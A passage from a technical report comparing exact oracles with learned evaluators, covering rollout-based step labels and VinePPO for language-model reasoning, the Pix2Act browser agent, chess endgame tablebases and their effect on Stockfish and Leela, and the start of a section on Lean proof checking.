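Zhang and colleagues tried requiring from one to seven successes in eight for a good label, and the results got worse as the threshold rose, even though *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that good labels based on only a few successes are the least reliable. A higher threshold keeps these doubtful steps in the data and marks them all as wrong, including correct steps from which the completer rarely succeeded.

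The Qwen team got better results by leaving out doubtful cases. It kept a solution only if the completions and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on this subset did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team also used this filter to build the 7-billion-parameter scorer it eventually released, which reached 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8.

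*StepWiser* (2025) also labels steps using completions and verified final answers, but it uses reinforcement learning to train a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict on each step.

### Replacing the value network during training

Reinforcement learning uses step values for a different purpose, which is to divide credit among the steps of a solution when only the final answer earns a reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains a value network to predict the reward from each point in a solution. The credit for a step, called its advantage, is the value after the step minus the value before it. The value should be v^p for the model in training, so a wrong step from which the model usually recovers should have a high value.

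*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) removed the value network and estimated each value from nine completions by the current model. Such an override is easy with text because a program can return to any point in a solution by giving the model the text up to that point, whereas many other environments can restart only from the beginning.

Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated reference values by running 256 completions from each step, which brings the standard error down to 0.03 or less. They then tested whether the value network of a 7-billion-parameter model could identify the best of five possible next steps. For most of the training run, it did so hardly more often than chance. Yet it scored well on the usual measure of fit, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. It could probably have done that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help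 compare steps within a problem.

The share of the value network's predictions that fell within 0.05 of the reference value never rose above 65%, while the share for the nine-completion estimates stayed between 70% and 90%. An estimate from nine completions can't fall within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, since the nearest possible success rates are 4/9 and 5/9. Many of the accurate estimates must therefore come from steps where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The network's errors grew towards the end of a solution, while the completions became more accurate, as AlphaGo's rollouts did late in the game.

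These completions made each training iteration up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Even so, the larger model matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.51 times less time, and the smaller one with 9 times fewer steps and 3 times less time. In tests with one, three and nine completions, more completions gave higher accuracy.

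*VinePPO* was thus good evidence against the value networks of 2024, but researchers have since built better ones. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that the earlier networks did badly partly because they had to produce a number in one pass. It uses a critic (a model that estimates values) that reasons in text before giving its estimate, and reports better results than both ordinary value networks and methods without a value network. *Hista and Numca* (2026) estimates values from the language model's internal activations, using about as much compute as GRPO, a popular algorithm that gives every part of an answer the same credit.

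*Trust the Critic More* (2026) goes further by training the model on a critic's score of the solution after each chunk of text, without finishing the solution. When earlier attempts at the problem have succeeded, the critic is given them as reference solutions. Leaving solutions unfinished avoids most of the computation that rollouts need, but the model trains directly against a learned score, so the critic's errors can influence it more. According to the review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), it is still an open question whether combining learned values with complete rollouts works better than rollouts alone.

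In some settings, rollouts have become faster in the same way as AlphaGo's, by using a simpler policy to choose moves. *ProAct* (2026) trains language-model agents to play games such as the number puzzle 2048. A model with 4 billion parameters takes 3 to 6 seconds per move, so the rollouts use random moves instead, and more than 1,000 of them finish in under 3 seconds. Their average is precise, but it estimates the value under random play rather than under the agent's own policy.

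### An interface agent with AlphaGo's mix

Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *From Pixels to UI Actions*, combined a value network with rollouts in a search, as AlphaGo did. Their agent, Pix2Act, takes only screenshots as input and operates a web browser with mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from human demonstrations of short tasks in the MiniWob++ benchmark, such as ticking the right boxes or picking a date.

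The agent's tree search runs 16 simulations for a decision. It rates a new state s as

λv(s) + (1 − λ)R(s)

where v(s) is the value network's estimate and R(s) is the return from a rollout of up to 20 steps with the agent's own policy. Here λ is the weight on the value network, the reverse of AlphaGo's convention. Shaw and colleagues set it to 0.1, so the rollout had 90% of the weight, or λ = 0.9 in AlphaGo's terms.

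They compared the settings on 12 difficult tasks. Without any search, the agent scored 28.8 out of 100.

| Evaluation of new states | λ in Pix2Act | λ in AlphaGo's convention | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout only | 0 | 1 | 74.2 |
| Mixed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 78.3 |
| Value network only | 1 | 0 | 57.4 |

Mixing the value network with rollouts scored highest, as it had in Go, but the gain over rollouts alone was only 4.1 points. That comparison had no error range and included only one intermediate weight. Rollouts alone did much better than the value network alone. Shaw and colleagues note that the network can misjudge states that are rare in the human demonstrations, and a search that tries unusual actions will reach such states. They found the network most useful on long tasks, where a rollout may end without any reward.

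The rollouts' error also has a different source than in Go, where much of it was sampling noise. Pix2Act always takes the action it rates highest, and the browser tasks are deterministic, so repeating a rollout would give the same result. Any error comes from the agent's policy failing where a better one would succeed.

### What a successful completion certifies

A rollout measures whether a step helps to finish the task. That is what makes a step good in a browser task, but a step in a mathematical argument can help and still be false.

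One successful completion proves that the model can get from this step to the known answer. Failures are weaker evidence, since a model that succeeds 31% of the time from this step would still fail eight times in a row 5% of the time. Rollouts from a different model may give the same step a different value, even though the step's correctness has not changed.

A rollout that matches the known answer is a reliable success only if that answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, covers an experiment that replaced reference answers in training with wrong ones taken from the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

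With reliable answers and enough completions, a rollout can show that a step is useful to a particular policy, which is what *VinePPO* needs. It doesn't show that the step is correct, so for users who want to know that, it fails Premise 3, that the anchor measures what its users meant to measure.

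## How endgame tablebases are built and how engines let them override an evaluation

An endgame tablebase stores v*, the result under best play by both sides, for every chess position with few enough pieces. A generator program computes these results in advance, and an engine (a program that plays chess) later looks them up. The lookup doesn't rely on a policy, which could miss the winning move, or a network, which could misjudge the position.

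The generator uses retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games and works backwards:

1. List every position with the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as a loss for the player to move, and every stalemate as a draw.
3. Mark a position as a win if at least one move leads to a position that the opponent loses.
4. Mark a position as a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins.
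5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.
6. Call all the remaining positions draws.

### A game small enough to solve by hand

Two players take turns moving a single token among seven positions, and a player who cannot move loses. The table lists the possible moves and the results of retrograde analysis.

| Position | Possible moves | Result for the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| T | none | loss |
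| A | to T | win in 1 |
| B | to A | loss in 2 |
| C | to A or B | win in 3 |
| D | to A or C | loss in 4 |
| E | to A or F | draw |
| F | to C or E | draw |

T is a loss by the rules. A is a win because it has a move to T, and no other position does. Only B, C, D and E have a move to A, and each might be a loss. B is a loss because it has no other move. C, D and E each have a second move whose result is unknown, so their own results can't be determined yet.

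C is a win because it has a move to B. D is then a loss, because both of its moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. F also has a move to C, but its other move goes to E, which is still undecided. No position has a move to D, so the process stops with E and F undecided.

E and F must be draws. If either had a move to a lost position, step 3 would have marked it as a win, and if all its moves led to won positions, step 4 would have marked it as a loss. So the player to move can always go to another leftover position, and the token moves back and forth between E and F forever.

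Rollouts with random moves would average 0 from C, which is a win, and +1/3 from F, which is only a draw, because a random opponent at E blunders half the time. Retrograde analysis avoids this error because it checks every move, regardless of how likely a player is to find it.

### Captures, promotions and checks on the result

A chess generator does the same with billions of positions. Ronald de Man, who wrote the Syzygy tablebases that most strong engines support, describes his latest program in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, posted on the forum TalkChess under the name syzygy. The program works backward from the wins it has just found to positions that might be losses, then checks the other moves in each position to verify that it is lost.

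Some of those moves lead to positions in other tables. A capture leaves one piece fewer, so the generator must build the smaller tables first. A promotion replaces a pawn without changing the number of pieces, so among tables of the same size, the generator must build those with fewer pawns first.

A generator has to account for every promotion, however unlikely. In its announcement of a new set of tables, *Op1*, the free chess server Lichess says that solving king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn requires 175 other eight-piece endings. If pawns could promote only to queens, it would require just eight. But players sometimes have to promote to a knight, bishop or rook, and a table that ignored this would give the wrong result for some positions.

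A finished table can also contain errors from faulty hardware or code. De Man's repository, *syzygy1/tb*, includes a program that checks whether a table's results and distances are consistent with each other. In the toy game, suppose a fault marks E as a win and F as a loss. E then has a move to a lost position, and both of F's moves lead to won positions, so a check of the results alone finds nothing wrong. A check that includes distances finds the error, because E's win must take one move more than F's loss, while F's loss must take at least one move more than E's win.

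De Man's program cannot check tables for endings with pawns where both sides have the same pieces, such as king and pawn against king and pawn. Researchers can also check a table by solving the ending again with different software. When de Man generated the table for four knights against two rooks in 2026, its statistics matched those that Marc Bourzutschky, a long-time endgame researcher, had obtained with his own generator.

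### Seven pieces, and part of eight

Syzygy covers every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced the final tables on Lichess in 2018. Bojun Guo had spent five months generating them on two machines, one with more than a terabyte of memory. The seven-piece tables hold 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. In checkers, which has fewer kinds of piece and only 32 playable squares, tables reach ten pieces. Ed Gilbert finished a ten-piece set for his program KingsRow in 2005.

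An eighth piece multiplies the number of chess positions by about 90.

| Tables | Legal positions | Storage | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven-piece endings | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 18.4 TB | complete |
| Eight pieces, op1 subset | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 63 TiB (69 TB) | complete and online |
| All eight-piece endings | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1,500–2,000 TB (estimate) | a few tables generated |

The op1 subset, which Bourzutschky and the Lichess developer Niklas Fiekas brought online, contains positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can get past the other without a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved. Other pawns may promote, but the result is still an op1 position. The subset can therefore be solved without the rest of the eight-piece tables. (It leaves out very lopsided endings, in which one side has only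 a king and a pawn.)

Only 120 of the 2,256 ways to place two pawns make an opposing pair, and op1 contains 1.3% of all legal eight-piece positions. Yet according to Lichess, about half of the eight-piece endings in real games belong to op1. The share is this high because every game starts with eight opposing pairs, and one of them often survives.

The other half will take much longer. A full set needs 2,520 tables, and de Man generated his first two in May 2026. He estimates that a table with exactly one pawn takes about a month on a machine like his, so the 792 tables of that kind would take one machine 66 years. Koistinen (2026), in the same TalkChess thread, calculated that 150 large hard disks could cut the whole job to about three years, but de Man thought this far too optimistic. The work can be split among many machines, but somebody would still have to store the two petabytes. De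 Man does not expect a full set before the end of 2030.

### The fifty-move rule

A tablebase gives the correct result under the rules its generator used, which may differ from the rules of the game being played. Syzygy leaves out positions in which a player still has the right to castle. This seldom matters, since players rarely still have that right in an ending with seven pieces.

Under the fifty-move rule, a player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, which is 100 plies (a ply is one move by one side). Some forced wins take longer than that. In one seven-piece position, Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture.

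Syzygy has two files for each combination of pieces. The WDL file stores the result (win, draw or loss). The DTZ file stores the distance to zeroing, meaning the number of plies until the winning side can force a capture, a pawn move or mate, with the defender delaying it as long as possible. A capture or pawn move resets the rule's counter to zero. *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the documentation of the python-chess library, lists five possible results for the player to move:

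| WDL value | DTZ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 100 | win |
| 1 | above 100 | "cursed win": mate can be forced, but the rule allows a draw |
| 0 | 0 | draw |
| −1 | below −100 | "blessed loss": the other side of a cursed win |
| −2 | −1 to −100 | loss |

A win can also be cursed because of a later phase. Suppose White can force a capture in 10 plies but then needs another 150 plies without a capture or pawn move. Syzygy then adds 100 to the distance, so the first position has a DTZ of 110.

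These values assume that a capture or pawn move has just reset the counter to zero. If the DTZ is 60 and the players have already made 50 plies without a capture or pawn move, the defender can claim a draw 10 plies before the winning capture, even though the WDL value is 2. The chess engine Stockfish avoids this mistake during search by looking up only positions where the counter is zero.

The op1 tables instead use distance to conversion, the number of moves until a winning capture, a promotion or mate, without accounting for the fifty-move rule. One op1 position is a win in 584 moves, which *Tablebase revelations* (2026) calls "of strictly theoretical interest" because it requires ignoring the rule. Lichess marks such results as uncertain.

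In over-the-board chess, the defender in a cursed win can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets players claim wins from seven-piece tables without applying that rule, so the same position counts as a win there. Premise 3, that the oracle's output is what its users meant to look up, can therefore fail even when the table has no errors.

### Removing moves before the search starts

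An engine can use a tablebase in three places, and the simplest is the root, the current position on the board. According to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page, if the root is in the tables, the engine first removes every move that would turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, taking the fifty-move rule into account. It then searches the remaining moves as usual.

This filter is stricter than one that removes only losing moves. In a winning position, it also removes moves that lead to a draw, however highly the learned scorer rates them. The scorer then chooses only among moves with the same exact result, so its errors cannot lose the engine half a point.

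The WDL file alone would not be enough for this. In many winning positions a player can move the king back and forth without giving up the win, and every such move passes a filter based only on results. After fifty of them the game is a draw. DTZ prevents this, because an engine that always chooses the move with the smallest distance must eventually reach a capture, pawn move or mate. According to python-chess, Stockfish looks for its own way to win and follows the DTZ values only if it finds none. The shortest route to a capture is often not the shortest route to mate, and it can look odd to a human.

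### Ending a line inside the search

Tables also help when the board has too many pieces for a direct lookup. When an engine searches from a ten-piece position, captures in some lines reduce the board to seven pieces. The engine then looks up the result and stops searching that line. It needs only the WDL files for this, and de Man recommends keeping them on a fast solid-state drive. For six-piece endings, the WDL files take up 68.2 GB and the DTZ files 81.9 GB.

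Stockfish gives a table win a score near 200, on a scale where 1 is worth roughly a pawn. This is far above any ordinary evaluation, so the learned scorer cannot override it. But an exact draw scores about zero, so if another move leads to a position outside the tables that the scorer wrongly rates at +0.9, the engine will choose that move over the draw.

The effect of an exact value on the choice of move depends on the search. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which Plaat classifies as backing up minimax values. Each position takes the value of the best move available to the player whose turn it is. If one reply to a move leads to a position that the tablebase lists as a loss for the engine, the opponent will choose that reply, and the move's score immediately drops to a loss.

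Monte Carlo tree search backs up averages, and here an exact loss can almost disappear. Take move A from the first example in this report, which has a learned score of +0.9 but loses by force, and move B, which has a score of +0.2. Suppose the search has visited A 99 times with an average of +0.9. On the next visit it finds the winning reply, which leads to a seven-piece position that the table lists as lost. The average falls only to

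(99 × 0.9 − 1) / 100 = 0.881

This is the same as mixing the exact value with the learned score at λ = 0.01. If every further visit follows the same reply and also returns −1, A's average drops below B's only after 58 losses in total. By then A has 157 visits, and a program that plays the most visited move may still choose A.

### Backing up proofs instead of averages

The remedy is to treat an exact value as a proof. Mark Winands, Yngvi Björnsson and Jahn-Takeshi Saito introduced a method for this in 2008, called MCTS-Solver, and tested it on the board game Lines of Action. When the search reaches a finished game, the method stores plus infinity for a win or minus infinity for a loss. It then applies two rules on the way back up the tree:

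- If any move leads to a position that the opponent has provably lost, the current position is a proven win.
- If every move leads to a position that the opponent has provably won, the current position is a proven loss.

These are steps 3 and 4 of retrograde analysis, applied only to the positions the search has visited. In the example, the opponent has one winning reply to A, so the position after A is a proven win for the opponent. A single visit is enough to prove that A loses, whatever the other 99 returned.

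A proof often stops partway up the search tree. Suppose the opponent replies to A, the program chooses its next move, and the tablebase lists the resulting position as lost for the program. The program might have had a better move, so until the search has refuted all the alternatives, the loss counts only as one more value in A's average.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, has used a version of this idea since 2019. In the forum post *Playing the endgame like a boss !!* (2019), jp relays news that release 0.21.2 has a feature called "sticky endgames", on by default, which improves play when the search finds a checkmate. The feature sounds "very non-zero" to jp, since programs of this family are supposed to learn chess without built-in help.

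Leela's code treats table results as finished games too, and later versions can also prove draws. They give each position a lower and an upper bound on its result, starting at −1 and +1. If one move leads to a proven draw and the others are unresolved, the lower bound rises to 0, because the player to move can no longer be forced to lose. Once the search shows that none of the other moves wins, the upper bound falls to 0 and the draw is proven. When a position's result becomes certain, the code corrects the averages further up the tree for the visits that had returned a learned estimate.

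Premise 1 requires the oracle's result to replace the learned score. A search that averages values does not meet this requirement even when it looks up an exact value, because the average still includes all the earlier estimates. A search that passes proven results up the tree does meet it, but only for moves whose results it proves before time runs out.

### Relabelling the training games

Tables can also correct the learned scorer. Leela's developers train its network on self-play games, in which the program sometimes picks a random move to vary the games. A random blunder in a winning endgame can turn the result into a draw, which would mislabel every earlier position in the game. Rescoring replaces the recorded result with the table's result near the end of the game, so these labels come from v* instead of one noisy game.

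Stockfish's developers have also used tablebase data in training NNUE, the small neural network that evaluates positions and runs quickly on an ordinary processor. Jouni (2023), in *Stockfish don't need tablebases. Is reason this?*, quotes the training notes for one such network, which mention rescoring with the six-piece tables and about 600 GB of seven-piece tables. Jouni asks whether the network therefore already contains the tablebase data.

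The network cannot contain much of the tablebase, because its file is tens of megabytes and the tablebase's exact results take up terabytes. It can only learn patterns from the corrected labels, so its output is an estimate even for a position whose exact result was in its training data. In another post in the thread Jouni started, Dietrich Kappe, who trains chess networks, points out that Leela's networks were already "pretty good" before rescoring, and that AlphaZero never used rescoring.

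## What tablebases change in practice, and the errors outside their reach

A chess game starts with 32 pieces, but complete tablebases cover only positions with seven or fewer. So the truth of premise 2, that the oracle covers the cases the optimiser produces, depends on how often an engine's search reaches a tabled position while the result is still undecided. Even then, the tablebase matters only if it changes the engine's move and the new move changes the outcome.

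Tables add roughly c × m × d points per game, where c is the share of games in which the search reaches a table in time, m is the share of those games in which the exact result changes the engine's move, and d is the average number of points the change is worth (a win counts 1 and a draw ½). A match between an engine with tables and the same engine without them measures only the product. For example, if tables add 0.02 points per game and each change is worth half a point, then tables changed a move in 4% of games. The search could have reached a table in 50% of games and changed its move in 8% of those, or reached one in 5% of games and changed its move in 80% of those.

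### Playing strength with and without tables

Stockfish's *Useful data* page reports the developers' tests of ten versions of the engine, each playing itself with six-piece tablebases on one side only. Each side had 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move. The tables were kept in RAM for fast lookups, and the testers let every game finish instead of stopping it once the engines' scores looked decisive.

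| Stockfish version | Evaluation | Elo gain from six-piece tables |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | written by hand | between 14.5 and 16.5 (error at most ±1.5) |
| 12 | neural | 7.2 ± 1.4 |
| 13 | neural | 11.1 ± 1.4 |
| 14 | neural | 7.3 ± 1.4 |
| 15 | neural | 2.7 ± 1.4 |

Between nearly equal opponents, a gain of 16 Elo adds 2.3 points per 100 games, while a gain of 2.7 Elo adds 0.4. The Chessprogramming wiki also gives 2.7 for Stockfish 15, but it took the figure from Stockfish's page, so it isn't an independent measurement.

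The gain was even smaller in a newer match of 50,000 games. Stockfish 17.1 with six-piece tables won 13,853 games and lost 13,671 against the same version without tables, a gain of 1.3 ± 1.5 Elo, which is consistent with no gain. Jouni Uski quoted the result from the Stockfish wiki in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, posted on TalkChess in October 2025.

The developers also tested how the gain depends on table size, using a development version of Stockfish 10, which still had the hand-written evaluation. Four copies, with no tables and with tables of up to four, five and six pieces, played a round robin of about 82,600 games each. Four-piece tables added nothing measurable, five-piece tables added 9 Elo and six-piece tables added 20, with an error of ±2 on each copy's rating. So the old engine did benefit from larger tables, and each extra piece added more than the one before.

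### Three explanations for the shrinking gain

The obvious explanation is that the neural network judges endgames better, which leaves the tables less to correct. The gain halved in version 12, the first with a neural evaluation. Uski's *Another tablebase test with SF14* tested this more directly with Stockfish 14, which could still run with either evaluation. He played 2,000 games with each, giving one side five- and six-piece tables. The tables gained 16.0 ± 7.8 Elo with the old evaluation and lost 0.9 ± 6.2 with the neural one. The difference of about 17 Elo has an error of roughly ±10, so it is unlikely to be chance. Newer search code can't explain it either, because both sets of games used the same version.

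Uski's result for the neural evaluation is lower than the 7.3 that the developers measured for the same version. His matches used different openings, and he kept the tables on a solid-state drive, where each lookup takes some thinking time. In later tests that started directly from endings, Uski found that tables could make an engine play worse for up to about a thousand games, until the computer had copied them into memory. Measured gains therefore already reflect this slowdown, which Ronald de Man suspects has become very small on modern hardware.

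Another explanation is that engines now search deeply enough to work out endings without help. The evidence for this is mixed. Stockfish improved by 231 Elo between versions 7 and 11 in the developers' fast matches, and in a test from the starting position, version 11 searched about half as many positions as version 9 to reach a depth of 20 plies. Yet the gain from tables stayed close to 16 Elo throughout. Extra thinking time did shrink the gain more clearly. When the developers gave Stockfish 10 six times as long, the gain from six-piece tables fell from about 20 Elo to 10.6 ± 2.3.

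That fall occurs even though a longer search should reach the tables earlier in the game, as a reply to Uski's Stockfish 14 post points out. Part of the reason is that slower games are drawn more often (71% against 59%), which leaves fewer results for tables to change. In a 2020 discussion of these figures, *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test*, Kai Laskos wrote that the draws couldn't explain all of the fall, and a rough calculation supports him. At the fast speed, the side with tables won about 57% of the decisive games. With the slower games' draw rate, the same share would give a gain of about 14 Elo. Deeper search could account for the remaining 3 or 4 points of the fall, though they are not much larger than the measurement error.

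The last explanation is that the networks have already learned from the tables in training, through rescoring, which uses the tables to correct training games. Leela Chess Zero's *TB Rescoring* (2018) announced a test of this method. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes a new option in the rescoring tool that writes out Leela's games as training data for Stockfish's type of network, so some rescored data can reach Stockfish. The tool won't run without Syzygy tablebase files. The release notes for Stockfish 18 mention training on over 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data.

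This route can hardly explain the first drop, though, because Stockfish 12 came out in 2020, before Leela's developers announced the conversion. It might have contributed to the later drops. To separate its effect from that of a general improvement in evaluation, somebody would have to train two otherwise identical networks, one on corrected labels and one on the original results, and then play each with and without tables.

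### How often the learned choice is wrong

Tables also let researchers count mistakes directly. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021), a master's thesis that extends Haque's paper with Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller, tested Leela on nine endings with three or four pieces. It covered every distinct position where the legal moves don't all lead to the same result, about 20.7 million in all. A mistake is a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win counts as correct.

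Haque compared a strong network with a weak one trained for only 60 updates from a random start. Each played first without search, choosing the move its policy rated highest, and then with 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations. The table shows the total number of mistakes across all nine endings.

| Simulations per move | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2,062,448 (10%) | 47,586 (0.23%) |
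| 400 | 171,949 (0.83%) | 714 (0.0035%) |
| 800 | 115,659 (0.56%) | 249 (0.0012%) |
| 1,600 | 79,991 (0.39%) | 89 (0.0004%) |

The weak network with 1,600 simulations made more mistakes than the strong network without any search, so better evaluation reduced errors more than search did here. With the strong network and 1,600 simulations, Leela made 89 mistakes, about one in every 230,000 positions. A tablebase override would correct them, but it would change very few moves in endings this small, and probably even fewer in tournaments, where engines search far more than 1,600 positions per move.

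In a few positions, the policy had picked the right move and all three searches replaced it with a wrong one. Haque traced such cases to the value network. When its estimates are wrong throughout the subtree below a move, every further simulation adds another wrong value to the average. These small, fully checked cases of exploitation are rare, but they show that search does not correct an error shared by all the positions it visits.

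*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) made a similar comparison on endings with up to five pieces, most of them with a black pawn. Without search, Stockfish 15.1 made a mistake in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. The rates varied widely between endings. With bishop and knight against a pawn, Stockfish made mistakes in 4.3% of won positions and 7.5% of drawn ones, but with queen and bishop against a pawn it did so in under 0.1% of drawn positions. In won positions with queen and rook against a pawn, its mistakes clustered where the pawn was under attack and a human player would usually take it. The pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly.

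Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850 to make the comparison fair. That is far below Stockfish's full strength, so the figures probably overstate its errors. Searching only 400 positions sharply reduced both engines' mistakes in the four endings where the researchers tried it.

Both studies sampled evenly from all legal positions, most of which would never come up in a game. Their averages are therefore only a rough guide to the error rate on positions that a search steers towards. That rate could be higher or lower.

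### Connect Four and Chomp

Chess tablebases cover only the end of the game, but in smaller games an exact solver covers every position, so researchers can check an engine from the first move. Kong, Ram and Yu trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026). In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board together with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

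For each game and board size, Kong and colleagues ran 60 complete self-play games and compared the moves with the solver's. They also tested a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Solver's move in full games | Games without a mistake | Solver's move in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | with solver labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
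| Chomp, 9×10 | standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | with solver labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | with solver labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

With standard training, the Connect Four program usually left the optimal line on its first or second move. These error rates are far higher than Leela's, but the programs are research models with a fraction of Leela's training. The definition of a mistake is stricter in Connect Four, because the solver gives faster wins higher scores. A move counted as a mistake may still win, but more slowly. Chomp is also unusually hard for neural networks. On square boards, where the winner can mirror the opponent's moves, the standard program matched the solver on every winning turn, but on the rectangular boards it often missed the winning move.

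The rows with solver labels come from a second version of the program, trained with an extra term that rewarded its policy for agreeing with the solver. This is a form of relabelling, and it left errors that an override would have prevented. On the 10×11 board, the program played all 60 of its own games perfectly but missed the solver's move in 6 of the 35 random positions, so testing it only on its own games would not have revealed these errors.

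In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) draw a distinction that fits this result. They call a program a champion if it wins its games and an expert if it finds the right move in every position. Their example is Nim, in which players remove counters from heaps and the winner depends on a parity calculation over all the heaps. On large boards, the value network did no better than guessing. Hiding one heap removes all information about who is winning, whereas a partly covered chess position still gives a good idea. Zhou and Riis argue that search often makes up for an imperfect network in chess.

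### Fortresses

Search makes up for much less of a scorer's error in a fortress, a position in which the weaker side sets up a barrier that the stronger side can't break, even if it is a queen ahead. Leela Chess Zero's *Achilles heel of chess engines* (2018) says that early engines were worse at fortresses than at anything else.

Deeper search helps less on a locked board than almost anywhere else, because every line of 30 or 40 plies ends with the same extra material and the scorer rates every one of those positions as winning. Alpha-beta search picks the best of these scores, which are all too high for the stronger side. The draw by the fifty-move rule is up to 100 plies away, and the stronger side can postpone it with a spare pawn move. An engine treats a repeated position as a draw, but it can avoid repetition by moving its pieces in a different order.

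Tablebases don't help either, because a search reaches them through captures and a fortress has no useful captures left. With 12 or 15 pieces on the board, a line gets down to seven only if one side gives its material away, so the coverage c is close to zero however fast the hardware is.

Roger Penrose composed a well-known example, a completely locked position in which Black has an enormous material advantage but White can draw by moving the king back and forth. Engines score it as winning for Black, according to a chess column in Business Standard, but an engine playing White still draws, even as it scores its own position as lost. The column also gives a more ordinary example, in which a queen can't win against a rook protected by a pawn next to its king.

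In other cases the misjudgement loses points. *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand*, an article on Chess.com, describes a game in which László Hazai offered his queen to Arshak Petrosian. Petrosian took it, the position locked, and the game was drawn. Engines also score the capture highest. Suppose the capture has a learned score of +6 but leads to a fortress, while a quiet move has a score of +3 but wins. The engine captures and loses half a point. Installing tablebases doesn't change this, because neither line gets close to a position they cover.

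Playing the line out can reveal the mistake. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes a chess puzzle in which the solvers found a line that left them two pawns up against a fortress. When they checked their answer against an engine, it preferred a different line, and its score showed that this line was also a draw only after they stepped through it move by move. A rollout does something similar, and it has no limit on the number of pieces. But it works only if the policy defends well enough to keep the fortress intact, and random moves would soon open it. The essay adds that Leela does no better than other engines on such positions.

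Stockfish 18 adjusts its evaluations during a search, using patterns found earlier in the same search. Its developers claim in the release notes that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but they give no figure for fortresses alone. The adjustment is still an estimate, so it can reduce the error, but these positions remain beyond what an oracle can evaluate.

### Errors that don't show up in Elo

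A gain of 1 or 2 Elo might suggest that learned evaluations have become almost as good as tables. Chris Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, argued roughly this in *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain*, a forum thread that Daniel Infuehr started in 2021. He said Stockfish's endgame knowledge was already worth as much as six-piece tables.

Another member, Sesse, replied that this doesn't follow. In a typical drawn ending, one side is a pawn or two ahead, and Stockfish without tables shows a clear advantage. The score is wrong, but the defender still holds the draw, and the side with the extra pawns had no winning move to miss. Tables would correct the score in thousands of such endings without changing any results. An error that raises every move's score equally doesn't affect match results, but it matters to a person using the engine to find out whether an ending is won.

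The matches also don't reveal errors that the opponent doesn't know how to exploit. The engine played a copy of itself, as in AlphaGo's tuning matches, so neither side would aim for a fortress that both misjudge. Human players do aim for fortresses when they are losing.

Many games are also effectively decided before the tables come into play. Yurikvelo, in the same thread, claimed that in fast games the decisive mistakes come before the first table lookups. He added that testers usually stop such games before any lookups start, though this was not true of the developers' ten-version series. If he is right about the mistakes, the small gain from the tables reflects low coverage at least as much as good evaluation. A match with six-piece tables would show the same gain even if the learned scorer misjudged one middlegame in ten.

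To count the errors outside the tables, researchers would need to know the true results of positions with ten or twenty pieces, and most of these are unknown. The exceptions are positions like Penrose's, where the board is so locked that a person can prove the draw by hand.

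## Proof checkers applied to the steps of a piece of reasoning

Tablebases settle a chess position only when few pieces are left, but a proof checker can verify a mathematical claim of any size if someone has written the claim in a formal language and found a proof. A proof checker can also show that a step is correct, which rollouts from a half-written solution cannot do.

Researchers who check the reasoning of language models often use Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Lean comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that its users have formalised.

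### From a proof script to a proof term

Here is a Lean theorem with a two-line proof. If p is true, and p implies q, then q is true:

```
theorem small_step (p q : Prop) (hp : p) (h : p → q) : q := by
  apply h
  exact hp
```

The first line introduces two propositions, p and q, and two hypotheses. Hypothesis `hp` is that p holds, and `h` is that p implies q. The goal, q, comes just before `:= by`, and the proof script, a list of commands called tactics, comes after it.

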